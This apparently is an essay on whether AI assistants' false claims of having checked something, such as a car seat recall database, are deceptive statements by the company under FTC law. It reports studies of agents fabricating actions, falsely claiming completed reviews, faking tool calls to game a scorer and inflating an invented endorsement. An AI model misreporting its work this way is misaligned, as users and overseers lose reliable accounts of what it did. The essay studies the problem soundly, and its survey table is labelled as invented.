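The researchers traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the numbers without proper support appeared in the files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. For example, a paper might report the accuracy of one model as the accuracy of another.

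A simple way to test a verification claim is to search the agent's files for the number it reported, but 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers passed that test. If an assistant looked up the wrong car seat, its activity log would still contain a real query and a real "no recalls" result. An investigator would have to compare the model number in the query with the one the parent gave.

A program can also fail to confirm a number that has a basis in the record. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that tried to match each number to the right experiment. When it confirmed a number, human reviewers agreed in 78 of 85 cases, but they could also trace most of the numbers it failed to confirm. Failing to find the basis for a statement is therefore weak evidence that the statement is false, unless the record is complete.

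Citations raise the same problem for Answer C, the bare statement with a link. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of commercial AI search engines by Liu and colleagues, which found that citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences. Search products have changed too much since then to treat this as a current estimate.

Even a current audit wouldn't measure exactly what matters for Answer C. An assistant can misreport a page it opened, or cite a page it never opened that happens to support the sentence. Comparing the sentence with the page shows whether the citation is accurate, but only the activity log can show whether the assistant opened the page.

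### Evidence from real use

Records of real use show that false verification claims also reach customers, although they don't provide a rate per conversation.

The chat logs that O'Brien and colleagues studied are the closest to ordinary consumer use. In 450 conversations about programming, a user seemed to expect something that the chatbot couldn't do, such as opening a web page or running code. The chatbot explicitly refused at some point in 138 of them (31%). In the other 69%, some answers included caveats, some offered the user a program to run instead, and some attempted the task without describing how, so not all of these conversations contained false claims.

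The refusal rate was 63% when users wanted an image or other non-text output and 25% when they wanted the chatbot to use the internet. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this may be because a text-only chatbot can't easily fake a picture but can describe a page it has never opened. In one conversation, a user asked the chatbot to call a random function to choose moves in a game, and it reported that the function had returned 3. When the user questioned this several turns later, the chatbot replied that its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples".

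Unlike the chatbot from 2023 and 2024, current assistants can often open the page, so they have fewer occasions to falsely claim that they did. But they can also take more kinds of action, any of which they could misreport.

More recent evidence comes mainly from complaints. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) lists 679 user reports of agents misstating what they had done. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so. There were only 52 reports of misstated references, but this may be partly because an unread source is harder to notice than an unchanged file.

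Smyth and colleagues also cite work by Tang and colleagues on 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 23% of the episodes in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with what the developer wanted.

Researchers have only recently begun to study false claims of checking by AI assistants. Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed 185 papers on the safety of AI-written code, published from 2020 to 2025, and found none on unsupported claims of action, a problem they labelled "deception" in users' complaints.

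In April 2025, Transluce, an AI research organisation, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. In a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, Transluce reported that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and that the model defended the fabrications when users challenged them.

Developers now look for the problem themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards (safety reports) that Anthropic publishes with its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. These documents would make it hard for either company to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem.

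### Training that rewards apparent success

Researchers have proposed several causes, which could all operate at once. The first is how developers score a model's work during training. If a grader sees only the final report, a report that claims full coverage may score higher than one that discloses a gap. Training would then unintentionally make the false claim more likely.

Smyth and colleagues consider this a possible explanation for their results but didn't test it. The most direct support they cite is OpenAI's account of o3. OpenAI attributed the model's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure.

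The GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI introduced that training, and they still falsely claimed a full review in 48% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't prove the training was useless, because there was no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison, and the file reviews were tedious rather than impossible.

False claims could also arise without any mistakes by a grader. If the training tasks were short enough for the model to do all the work every time, "I read every file" would always have been true, and training would never have included a case where the report and the work differed. The difference would appear only when a customer supplied a much longer job. Both this explanation and the first predict that false claims increase as tasks become more laborious, so both fit the fact that simpler folders rarely produced them.

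Agents have sometimes faked tool calls as well as making false reports. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scorer to read those transcripts, so a record of tool calls is good evidence only if the agent can't write to it.

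### Imitation of human reports

A model could also learn to write "I checked" from the human writing in its training data, even if no grader ever rewarded it for a false report.

The old chat logs offer some indirect support. The chatbot that O'Brien and colleagues studied couldn't carry out agent tasks, yet it wrote that it had tested code and reviewed files. Rewards for agent tasks therefore can't be the whole explanation. But OpenAI had also trained the chatbot's underlying models on human ratings of their answers, so the logs can't show whether the false claims came from imitation or reward.

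In a small experiment, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve or reject it. In some approvals, the model restated the faulty step in its usual, correct form. It also wrote that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The model seems to have described the expected proof instead of the one it was given. The researchers present this as an interpretation, and none of the studies here tests imitation directly.

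### Unclear output from tools

There is better experimental evidence that misleading tool output causes false claims, because researchers can change the output and keep everything else the same.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how a model responds when a tool returns an unusable result, such as gibberish when a user asks for an account balance. When the tool reported an error, the model never gave a misleading answer under a typical business prompt. It gave one 45% of the time when the tool reported "ok" but had blanked out the value, and 8% of the time when the result was empty. In the car seat case, software might report a successful search but return no data, and the assistant might then tell the parent that there are no recalls.

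This experiment mainly used the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the pattern also appeared in three other models. The researchers counted an answer as misleading even if the model merely repeated the unusable value, which would confuse a customer but probably not deceive one. Adding one sentence that required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate of misleading answers from 14% to under 1%.

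Clear error messages aren't always enough to make a model report a failure. The broken file readers in the study by Guo and colleagues also returned errors, and most models often failed to mention them. One likely reason is that those agents could guess or look elsewhere for a plausible answer. Sethi and colleagues asked about fictional private records, so the model had no other way to find the value.

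In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) found a similar problem in a working research assistant for a historical archive. Its search tool returned at most 20 documents and introduced them with "Found 20 document(s)", even for a year with 4,772 matches. Another tool reported "Searched the FULL text" after searching only the first million characters.

Jeffries collected 1,200 answers from recent Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, which were given the same search results with either misleading or clear wording. With the misleading wording, every answer about search coverage in the main sample made an unsupported claim. Clear wording cut that to 8%, and cut unsupported claims about the total number of documents from 62% to zero. It barely helped with another type of error, in which the models confused two numbering systems.

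The clear wording sometimes included instructions on how to use the information, so the experiment doesn't show how much the facts alone would have helped. It does show that a log can support a false claim. If an assistant writes "I searched the full text" because its tool reported that, an investigator who reads only the tool's output will conclude that the statement is true. Jeffries found that AI verifiers made the same mistake, accepting prepared false answers in 90 out of 90 judgments when they saw the misleading output. They rejected the same answers in 90 out of 90 judgments when they saw the clear version. The error came from ordinary, human-written software, so a company couldn't blame it entirely on the unpredictability of language models.

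### Claims relayed between models

When several models work together, one can repeat another's claim without checking it. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an example from the AI Village, a project in which AI agents share a group chat and pursue goals on the open internet. The agents built a tool to help people find out which benefits they could claim and emailed charities about it. Only Heifer International replied, and it declined.

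Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The agents then repeated the claim in stronger forms. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to other organisations that Heifer had adopted the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally, even though it had received its own rejection from Heifer and recorded it correctly in its notes.

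This is an anecdote about 2025 models, and it doesn't provide a rate. It also doesn't show that relaying was necessary, because the same agents invented endorsements for a puzzle game without a misleading message from a colleague.

Anthropic has warned that a more recent model, Claude Opus 5, "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Smyth and colleagues quote this warning from the model's system card, and their experiment with subagents fits it, since the reviews that remained incomplete were more often misleading. But they didn't test whether the false statements came from the subagents or from the agent that wrote the final report.

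## Whether an assistant's answer is a statement by the company

Section 5 applies to companies and people, not to software, so a false "I checked" matters only if it counts as a company's own statement. That is easier to show for some companies than for others.

The parent could have asked about the car seat on a shop's website, where a bot answers questions about the seats the shop sells. They could have asked a general assistant that a company such as OpenAI offers directly to the public. Or they could have used a parenting app whose assistant runs on a model from a developer they had never heard of.

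### A shop's bot and the shop's own goods

The shop has the weakest defence. Air Canada was in a similar position and lost. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but a page it linked to said they couldn't. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

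Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

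*Moffatt* is a modest precedent. In an email to a group of private-law scholars, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Judging by the decision, neither side had a lawyer. Air Canada didn't explain its argument or say how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the bot may not have used a large language model. But the tribunal had to find that the airline had been careless, which the FTC would not have to prove.

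A higher court in Germany later reached a similar result under a law closer to Section 5. A consumer association sued Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the company's chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they didn't hold. According to the law firm Härting, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in May 2026 that the chatbot's answers were the company's own conduct, so the company itself had breached unfair-competition law. The ruling isn't final. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the company can appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

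In both cases, the bot was describing the business's own fares or staff. "I checked our warehouse, and the seat is in stock" would be much the same kind of statement, because it helps the shop sell the seat.

### When the answer is the product

The provider of a general assistant is in a different position, because its customers come for the answers themselves, and most of those answers are about goods that others sell.

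German courts have held such a provider responsible too. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams. The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), treated the summary as Google's own content. PPC Land reports that the court can fine Google up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026), the court reasoned that an overview composes a new account instead of listing results, and that this one made assertions that appeared in none of the cited pages. Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so it had to answer for the output. Google has said it will appeal. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches* describes a similar order from Aachen against Google's AI Mode. The Munich case supports attributing the words to Google,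 but it protected the business that the AI had described and doesn't decide when a user has been deceived.

In the United States, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation, alleging that its AI had generated false claims that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), Google argued mainly that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication to other people or the necessary state of mind. For the purposes of its motion, it accepted that an AI output can be defamatory. The court let the case proceed without deciding whose statements the outputs were.

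In defamation law, it can matter that no employee chose the words. A public figure who sues must prove that the people responsible for the statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which may be difficult if nobody at the company saw the sentence before the user did. Section 5 of the FTC Act does not require proof of knowledge or recklessness. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) strongly criticizes the FTC's draft accuracy statement but agrees with it that a company's motive is irrelevant to liability for deception.

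The case for attributing the statement to the company is also stronger for "I checked" than for "it is clear", because "I checked" describes what the assistant has just done for this customer, while "it is clear" describes a car seat that another company made. If a garage's invoice lists "brakes inspected" and nobody inspected them, the garage has misdescribed its own work, whether a mechanic typed the line or the billing software added it. A company that sells access to an assistant with a search tool similarly misdescribes its service when the assistant reports a search that never happened.

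The company may argue that the user's prompt shaped the answer, which is sometimes a good defence. If a user asks for a story in which a mechanic says "I checked the recall database", nobody has claimed to check anything. If a user tells the assistant to begin every answer with "I checked", the words are largely the user's own. But the parent only asked a question. Even if the parent had written "Please check the database", they wouldn't be responsible for the assistant's false claim that it had.

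The full conversation will usually show which kind of case it is. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had admitted to deliberate bias against him, and Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the admission. The Delaware Superior Court refused to assume this before seeing any evidence.

### The developer behind someone else's product

A parent using the parenting app sees the app's name, not the model developer's. *Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling suggest that the app's company is responsible for what its assistant says, and buying the model from another firm probably wouldn't change that. It is less clear whether the model developer is also responsible.

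In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against a manufacturer that sold underwear under wool labels, although some of it contained as little as 10% wool. The retailers who bought the underwear knew what the labels meant, but the manufacturer had given them the means to mislead shoppers. A developer could be liable on similar reasoning if it supplies a model that it knows will report checks that were never done. The comparison is imperfect because the manufacturer wrote the misleading labels itself, while a model produces false reports only some of the time and depends on tools and instructions that the developer may never see.

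Those tools and instructions could determine which company is more to blame. If the app's company tells the model to reassure customers that it has checked everything, that company is mostly responsible for the false claim. The same is true if its search tool reports success but returns nothing, a failure that made false answers much more common in experiments by Sethi and colleagues. If the tool returns a clear error and the model still writes "I checked", the developer's training is a more likely cause. The FTC could act against both companies, but it should direct an order to a company that can fix the problem.

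Courts have begun to consider similar questions outside deception law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had been talking with a chatbot. A report carried by Middle Tennessee State University says the judge also let claims proceed against Google for its alleged role in helping to develop the technology. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit indicated that when an AI agent accesses a computer, the federal hacking law treats a person, not the agent, as the one accessing it. Techdirt observed that the difficulty is working out who that person is.

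### Encyclopedias, newspapers and the limits of advertising law

The main objection to attribution is that the answer, though it is the company's speech, is not the kind of speech the FTC may police. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a think tank's response to the FTC draft accuracy statement, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) write that an AI system's developers are speaking when it answers a question, but argue that this speech is generally not commercial. Commercial speech, in its narrowest definition, only proposes a transaction. The First Amendment protects it less than other speech, and doesn't protect it at all if it is misleading.

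They support this with the FTC's history. Encyclopaedia Britannica promised its readers the "sum of human knowledge" in 1910. The FTC later brought cases against encyclopedia publishers over how they sold their books, but never over whether the articles were accurate. In 2004, it received a complaint that Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced", was deceptive. The FTC's chair, Timothy Muris, declined to act because the agency would have had to evaluate the content of the news. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) quotes him as calling this a "task the First Amendment leaves to the American people".

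*FTC v. Agora Financial*, a case about a diabetes book, helps both sides. According to Szóka and colleagues, a federal court in Maryland declined to judge the book's medical claims because the publisher was selling a book and not a treatment. But the court found two misrepresentations in the advertisements. One was that the book's programme had been "scientifically proven" to reverse diabetes in 28 days, when there was no evidence of any such testing. The court could reject this false claim of testing without deciding how to treat diabetes. The claim appeared in an advertisement, though, and an AI company would say that its assistant's answers are like the text of the book.

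*Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) offers a broader test. A condom manufacturer mailed pamphlets, some of which discussed sexual health in general. The U.S. Supreme Court treated them as commercial speech because they were advertisements, they referred to a product and the manufacturer had an economic motive for mailing them, although none of these features was enough alone. A provider that charges for its assistant also has an economic motive, and "I checked" refers to its own service. But Answer A isn't an advertisement in the usual sense. The Court said that speech needn't have all three features to be commercial, so *Bolger* doesn't settle whether Answer A is commercial speech.

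Szóka and colleagues dispute the FTC's statement that motive is irrelevant. They cite *Bolger* to argue that speech without an economic motive isn't commercial. Their argument is compatible with Sayyed's point, because the FTC may have to show that a company was trying to make money, but not that it was trying to deceive.

The hardest comparison for the FTC is probably a consumer magazine that falsely says it tested forty car seats. The claim would be easy to disprove, but the FTC has traditionally not taken action over claims in articles. One difference is that a magazine chooses what to investigate and publishes the same article to everyone, while an assistant reports on work that one customer asked it to do. No court seems to have decided whether that difference is enough to justify treating the assistant's claim differently.

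EU consumer law depends less on whether a statement resembles an advertisement. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers conduct directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product, so it can cover a false report made while supplying a service.

### The First Amendment dispute

*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argues that developers exercise editorial judgment when they choose training data, reward some answers over others and write a model's instructions. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how social media platforms could moderate posts. The U.S. Supreme Court said that platforms engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts, and that the government can't change that selection to correct what it sees as bias.

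The three groups argue that the FTC would obviously violate press freedom if it told newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer on the grounds that readers expect accuracy, and they see no reason to treat an AI model differently. They accept that the FTC may pursue "specific false statements tied to concrete commercial injuries" and police AI companies' marketing, but they say it can't regulate the substance of AI systems' output. "I checked" is hard to classify under this distinction because it is both part of the system's output and a claim about the company's service.

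*Moody* didn't decide whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett wrote that if a platform lets a large language model decide which posts to remove, it may be unclear whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice.

Her question creates a difficulty for AI companies. A company that says no employee chose the words weakens its claim that they are its own protected expression. If it says they are its expression, it largely concedes that it made the statement.

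The company can partly avoid this by relying on its users' rights. According to Courthouse News, Judge Anne Conway wrote in *Garcia* that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she was not prepared to hold that they were. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. The free-speech organisation FIRE calls her First Amendment analysis cursory on its page about the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed it. A right to receive information seems a weak reason to protect the false claim "I checked", because a parent gains nothing from hearing about a search that never happened.

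The usual answer to the First Amendment objection is that the Constitution doesn't protect fraud. Sayyed cites *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a counsellor's challenge to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court listed fraud among the few traditional categories of speech that the government can regulate based on content without automatically facing strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. But the decision also helps AI companies, because the Court said that a law's label doesn't determine whether it regulates speech, and that strong protection against viewpoint discrimination applies even when a licensed professional talks to one client. The FTC therefore couldn't avoid the First Amendment just by calling an assistant's answers a service.

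The exception for fraud is also narrower than Section 5, because fraud usually requires the speaker to know that a statement is false or not care whether it is, while Section 5 also covers honest mistakes. If a company had repeatedly seen its assistant claim checks it hadn't made and done nothing, the FTC might be able to rely on the exception. If the company didn't expect the false "I checked", the FTC would probably have to show that the statement was misleading commercial speech, which depends on the question that *Bolger* leaves open.

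### Claims about a process and claims about the world

Sayyed suggests narrowing the dispute by confining the FTC's theory to objectively verifiable matters, such as whether a system "followed a stated constraint, consulted identified sources, or avoided specified data". The agency would not judge an essay's viewpoint or persuasiveness, or the quality of marriage advice.

An assistant might tell a voter, "I read the budget office's report, and this tax plan will slow growth." The FTC would have to take a side in an economic and political argument to decide whether the plan will slow growth. But it could determine whether the assistant opened the report with only a complete activity log, and the result wouldn't depend on which party had proposed the plan. Muris's reason for leaving Fox News alone therefore doesn't apply to the claim about reading the report.

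The remedy would also interfere less with the company's speech. An order against false reports of checking would let the assistant keep saying that the plan will slow growth. The company could comply by having the assistant read the report or by removing the words "I read the budget office's report".

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object in their comments that any federal accuracy standard is based on content, because applying it requires examining what a system said. The same is true of a rule against false claims of checking, and of ordinary false advertising law. Their more serious worry is that officials would punish opinions they dislike, but whether a search took place is a question of fact. Under Sayyed's limit, a hostile agency could still choose its targets for political reasons.

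Some claims about a process are also harder to test than others. "I considered both sides fairly" describes a process but also contains a judgment. Answer D, the bare "It is clear", doesn't mention a process, so the FTC would first have to prove that readers infer one.

Sayyed would also keep and expand the draft statement's distinction between deliberate steering and hallucinations caused by technological limits. Depending on how far the FTC extended this distinction, it could exclude many of the false claims of checking that his other proposal would cover.

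### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider", as Reason quotes it. If someone posts a defamatory comment on Facebook, for example, that person is liable and Facebook's owner, Meta, is not.

To use this defence, an AI company would have to show that somebody else provided the words "I checked". Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, agrees that it wouldn't protect the company behind a chatbot. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) thought the protection "almost certainly" doesn't extend to AI-generated content, but noted no court had definitively settled the question. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to expressly exclude generative AI from the protection, but Senator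 Ted Cruz blocked it.

The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue the opposite about tools that help advertisers create social media ads. They say that the output depends on what the user enters, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. In *Bouck*, a court nevertheless let claims proceed on the theory that such tools can make a platform a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that this was an early ruling and doesn't bind other courts.

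Even if Baran and colleagues are right about advertisements, their argument hardly applies to the car seat case, because an advertiser who enters a fraudulent offer supplies the substance of the fraud, while the parent only asked a question. An assistant that accurately quotes a manufacturer's web page would have a better case for immunity, because the manufacturer wrote those words, but the manufacturer did not write the assistant's claim to have opened the page. Similarly, the Munich court denied Google the EU's protections for hosts and search engines because it regarded the overview as Google's own content.

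A company with a plausible Section 230 defence may also have to wait longer to benefit from it. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial court denies it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that the ruling will make services fight long and expensive lawsuits. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes a similar complaint. An AI company sued in California could have to hand over its activity logs before an appeals court decides whether Section 230 applies.

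## When an answer implies a check: the net-impression test

Even if an assistant's answer counts as the company's own statement, the FTC still has to show what the answer conveys. The meaning of "I checked the recall database today" is hard to dispute. If the FTC objects to "It is clear", however, the company will reply that its assistant never mentioned a check.

The FTC and the courts settle such disputes by looking at the net impression, the overall message a representation leaves with its audience. That message can be false even if every sentence is true.

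### How the FTC finds an implied claim

The FTC first reads the representation as a whole. In a passage from its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, quoted by Szóka and colleagues, the agency says it will examine "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". In a television advertisement, that includes the pictures, the product's name and the order in which things appear. In a chat, it would include the user's question, the answer, and any links or progress labels.

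The FTC then asks whether the implied claim is reasonably clear on the face of the representation. If it is, the commissioners can find the claim by reading or watching the representation, which lawyers call facial analysis. If it isn't, they need extrinsic evidence, meaning outside evidence of how people understand the representation. This can be a survey, expert opinion, consumer testimony, or a copy test, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what they took it to mean. The FTC has also committed to considering any such evidence that a party introduces, so a company can use a survey to challenge a reading that seemed obvious to the commissioners.

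*Kraft v. FTC* (1992) is the leading case on facial analysis. Kraft was competing with cheaper imitation cheese slices, so it truthfully advertised that each of its Singles was made from five ounces of milk. The advertisements also mentioned the calcium that growing children need and showed milk pouring into a glass. The FTC found an implied claim that a slice contained as much calcium as five ounces of milk, which was false because processing removes about 30% of the calcium. The FTC also found a false implied claim that Singles had more calcium than most imitation slices.

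Kraft argued that the FTC couldn't find an implied claim without evidence from consumers. The Seventh Circuit disagreed, reasoning that implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible and that the commissioners can rely on their own judgement about the obvious ones. The court also warned them against looking for claims that hardly anyone would imagine. The FTC therefore won without proving what share of viewers had understood the advertisements as it did.

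In *Telebrands* (2005), the FTC considered Telebrands' advertisements for the Ab Force, a $10 electronic belt that makes the stomach muscles twitch. The advertisements didn't expressly promise that the belt would improve anyone's figure. They reminded viewers of other companies' infomercials for ab belts, which promised great abs without exercise, and pointed out that those belts cost as much as $120. Trim models wore the Ab Force on screen. Telebrands said it was only comparing prices. The FTC found implied claims that the belt caused loss of weight or fat, built well-defined muscles and was an effective alternative to exercise. It relied on facial analysis, meaning a reading of the advertisements themselves, and used a copy test as further support. The Fourth Circuit upheld the FTC's order in 2006.

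In *Telebrands*, viewers got much of the message from what they already knew about similar products. A user might likewise assume that an AI assistant searched before giving a bare answer, because search engines work that way or because the assistant searched before its previous answer.

The FTC relied more on consumer surveys in *ECM BioFilms* (2017). ECM sold manufacturers an additive that it said made plastic biodegradable. It expressly and falsely claimed that treated plastic would break down in a landfill within nine months to five years. It was harder to determine what "biodegradable" implied on its own, since the word includes no time limit. Based on the surveys, the FTC found that it implied complete breakdown within five years. One survey's estimates of the share of consumers who understood it that way ranged from roughly 20% to 52%, depending on the question. One commissioner disagreed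 that the evidence was good enough, but the Sixth Circuit upheld the finding.

No court has set a minimum share for the "significant minority" that the FTC must show was misled, but the ECM estimates were enough. In *Firestone* (1973), a case about tyre advertisements, the Sixth Circuit wrote that it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers. A company therefore probably can't defend itself by showing that most users understood its assistant correctly.

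### Puffery and double meanings

A company may also argue that a claim is puffery, a boast so vague or exaggerated that ordinary buyers don't take it as fact. The FTC generally doesn't pursue puffery. Courts ask whether the claim is specific enough to prove false.

Szóka and colleagues give the example of Fox News, which replaced "Fair and Balanced" in 2017 with "Most watched. Most trusted." They consider "most trusted" purely subjective, whereas ratings can show whether a channel is the most watched. They also cite a suit in which the conservative media organisation PragerU accused YouTube of breaking its promises about free expression. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the false advertising claim because statements such as "everyone deserves to have a voice" are opinion or puffery.

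"I checked the recall database today" isn't puffery, because an activity log can prove it false. "I've thought hard about this" is probably puffery. "I researched this thoroughly" is partly puffery, because people can disagree about what counts as thorough, but the claim to have done research is false if the assistant looked nothing up.

A seller is also liable for a claim's false meaning even if the claim has another reasonable meaning that is true. ECM could argue that its plastic would biodegrade eventually, but that was no defence if a significant minority of consumers expected it to biodegrade within five years.

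Suppose an assistant writes, "Based on the recall notices, it is clear." The company might say the statement is true in a sense because the model's training text included recall notices. But the parent could reasonably take it to mean the assistant had just checked the notices. The FTC would only need to show that enough reasonable users understood it that way, even if the company's reading was also reasonable.

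### Where facial analysis stops

Answer A ("I checked the recall database today and it is clear") is an express claim, so the FTC doesn't need to interpret it. The company couldn't plausibly argue that "checked" referred to the model's training, since the sentence names a database and a day.

Answer B ("Having reviewed the notices, it is clear") is nearly as easy, because it explicitly reports a review. Facial analysis might not establish how thorough the claimed review was, since readers could reasonably disagree about whether "reviewed" means reading each notice in full or looking through the titles. The difference would matter if the assistant had seen a list of titles, but in the example it saw nothing.

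Answer C ("It is clear", with an unopened link) could convey that the linked page supports the answer, and also that the assistant opened the page. The first claim seems clear enough on its face if the link directly follows the sentence. The second depends heavily on the layout. A label such as "Source" indicates where the answer came from, so the FTC would have a good argument for facial analysis. "Search for recalls here" points the reader to the database without suggesting that the assistant has opened it. A link with no label falls between the two, and the FTC should probably test how users interpret it.

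Whether Answer D ("It is clear") implies a check can depend on the parent's question. If the parent wrote, "Can you check whether this seat has been recalled?", the answer reads as a report of the result. Similarly, if you ask a friend to check whether the oven is off and she replies "It's off", you assume that she looked. The FTC could reasonably find by facial analysis that the answer implies a check. If the parent only asked, "Is this seat under recall?", nothing in the exchange mentions checking, and facial analysis can't establish the implied claim.

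An older FTC case, *Leonard Porter* (1976), supports this limit. Sellers in Alaska offered unmarked souvenirs, and the FTC's lawyers alleged that buyers would wrongly assume that Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The Commission dismissed the complaint because the lawyers hadn't shown that buyers assumed this, and it wouldn't infer it from the souvenirs alone. Similarly, the user may assume something about how the company produced Answer D, but the answer itself gives no clear sign of it.

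Other parts of the screen could still give that sign. The app might show "Live search on" above the chat, or the assistant's last three answers might have followed real searches and looked exactly like this one. The FTC would therefore be wise to bring a case about a particular product and conversation, instead of asking a court to decide what bare answers imply in general.

### A copy test for Answers C and D

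A copy test could resolve most of the uncertainty about Answers C and D. Researchers would recruit adults who ask AI assistants about products and randomly assign 900 of them to three equal groups. Each group would see the same question, "Is this seat under recall?", in the same chat window. The first group would see Answer C and the second Answer D. The third, the control group, would see "It is clear, though I haven't looked anything up."

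The control group is necessary because some people will say that the assistant searched no matter what they read. They may be guessing, reading carelessly or agreeing with whatever the questionnaire suggests. The researchers would subtract their share from the share in each test group:

net rate = share in the test group − share in the control group

The questionnaire would begin with an open question, such as "What, if anything, did the answer tell you about how the assistant reached it?" Coders who didn't know which answer each person had seen would then count the replies that mentioned a lookup. Open questions don't suggest answers to people, but they miss impressions people don't think to mention.

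The researchers would then ask a closed question about whether the answer said or suggested that the assistant had looked in a recall database, that it had not, or neither. Participants could also choose "don't know", and half of them would see the options in reverse order. The researchers could add a decoy question, such as whether the answer said or suggested that the assistant had telephoned the manufacturer. If many participants said yes to that too, the closed questions would be measuring guesswork.

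All the figures in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Reports that the assistant looked it up | Answer C | Answer D | Control | Net rate for C | Net rate for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 24% | 9% | 2% | 22% | 7% |
| Closed question | 61% | 38% | 15% | 46% | 23% |

With 300 people in each group, the closed-question net rates would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. On these invented figures, the FTC would have a strong case on Answer C. On Answer D, it would rely on the 23%, while the company would point to the 7% and argue that the closed question had suggested the idea of a search. Subtracting the control group's rate partly addresses that argument, because that group saw the same closed question.

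The choice of control could decide the case on Answer D. The control answer includes a statement that there was no lookup, which corrects anyone who believes that assistants always search. The net rate for Answer D therefore includes people who already believed this before reading the answer. A company would prefer to use as the control a fourth group that saw the question but no answer, and was asked how they expected the assistant to find one. If 30% of this group expected a lookup, Answer D would have added only 8 points to that figure.

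The FTC could respond by citing *ECM BioFilms*, where the survey respondents also brought their own beliefs about biodegradable products. But ECM chose a word that called up those beliefs, whereas "It is clear" contains no such word. The FTC might do better to treat Answer D as an omission, arguing that users expect a lookup and that the company misled them by not disclosing that there wasn't one. The no-answer group would help support that argument, because it measures what users expect.

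### The FTC draft accuracy statement

In its draft accuracy statement of July 2026, the FTC infers an implied claim from the whole AI industry's marketing, without a copy test. The FTC (2026) announced the proposal after a 2–0 vote, in response to an executive order from President Trump.

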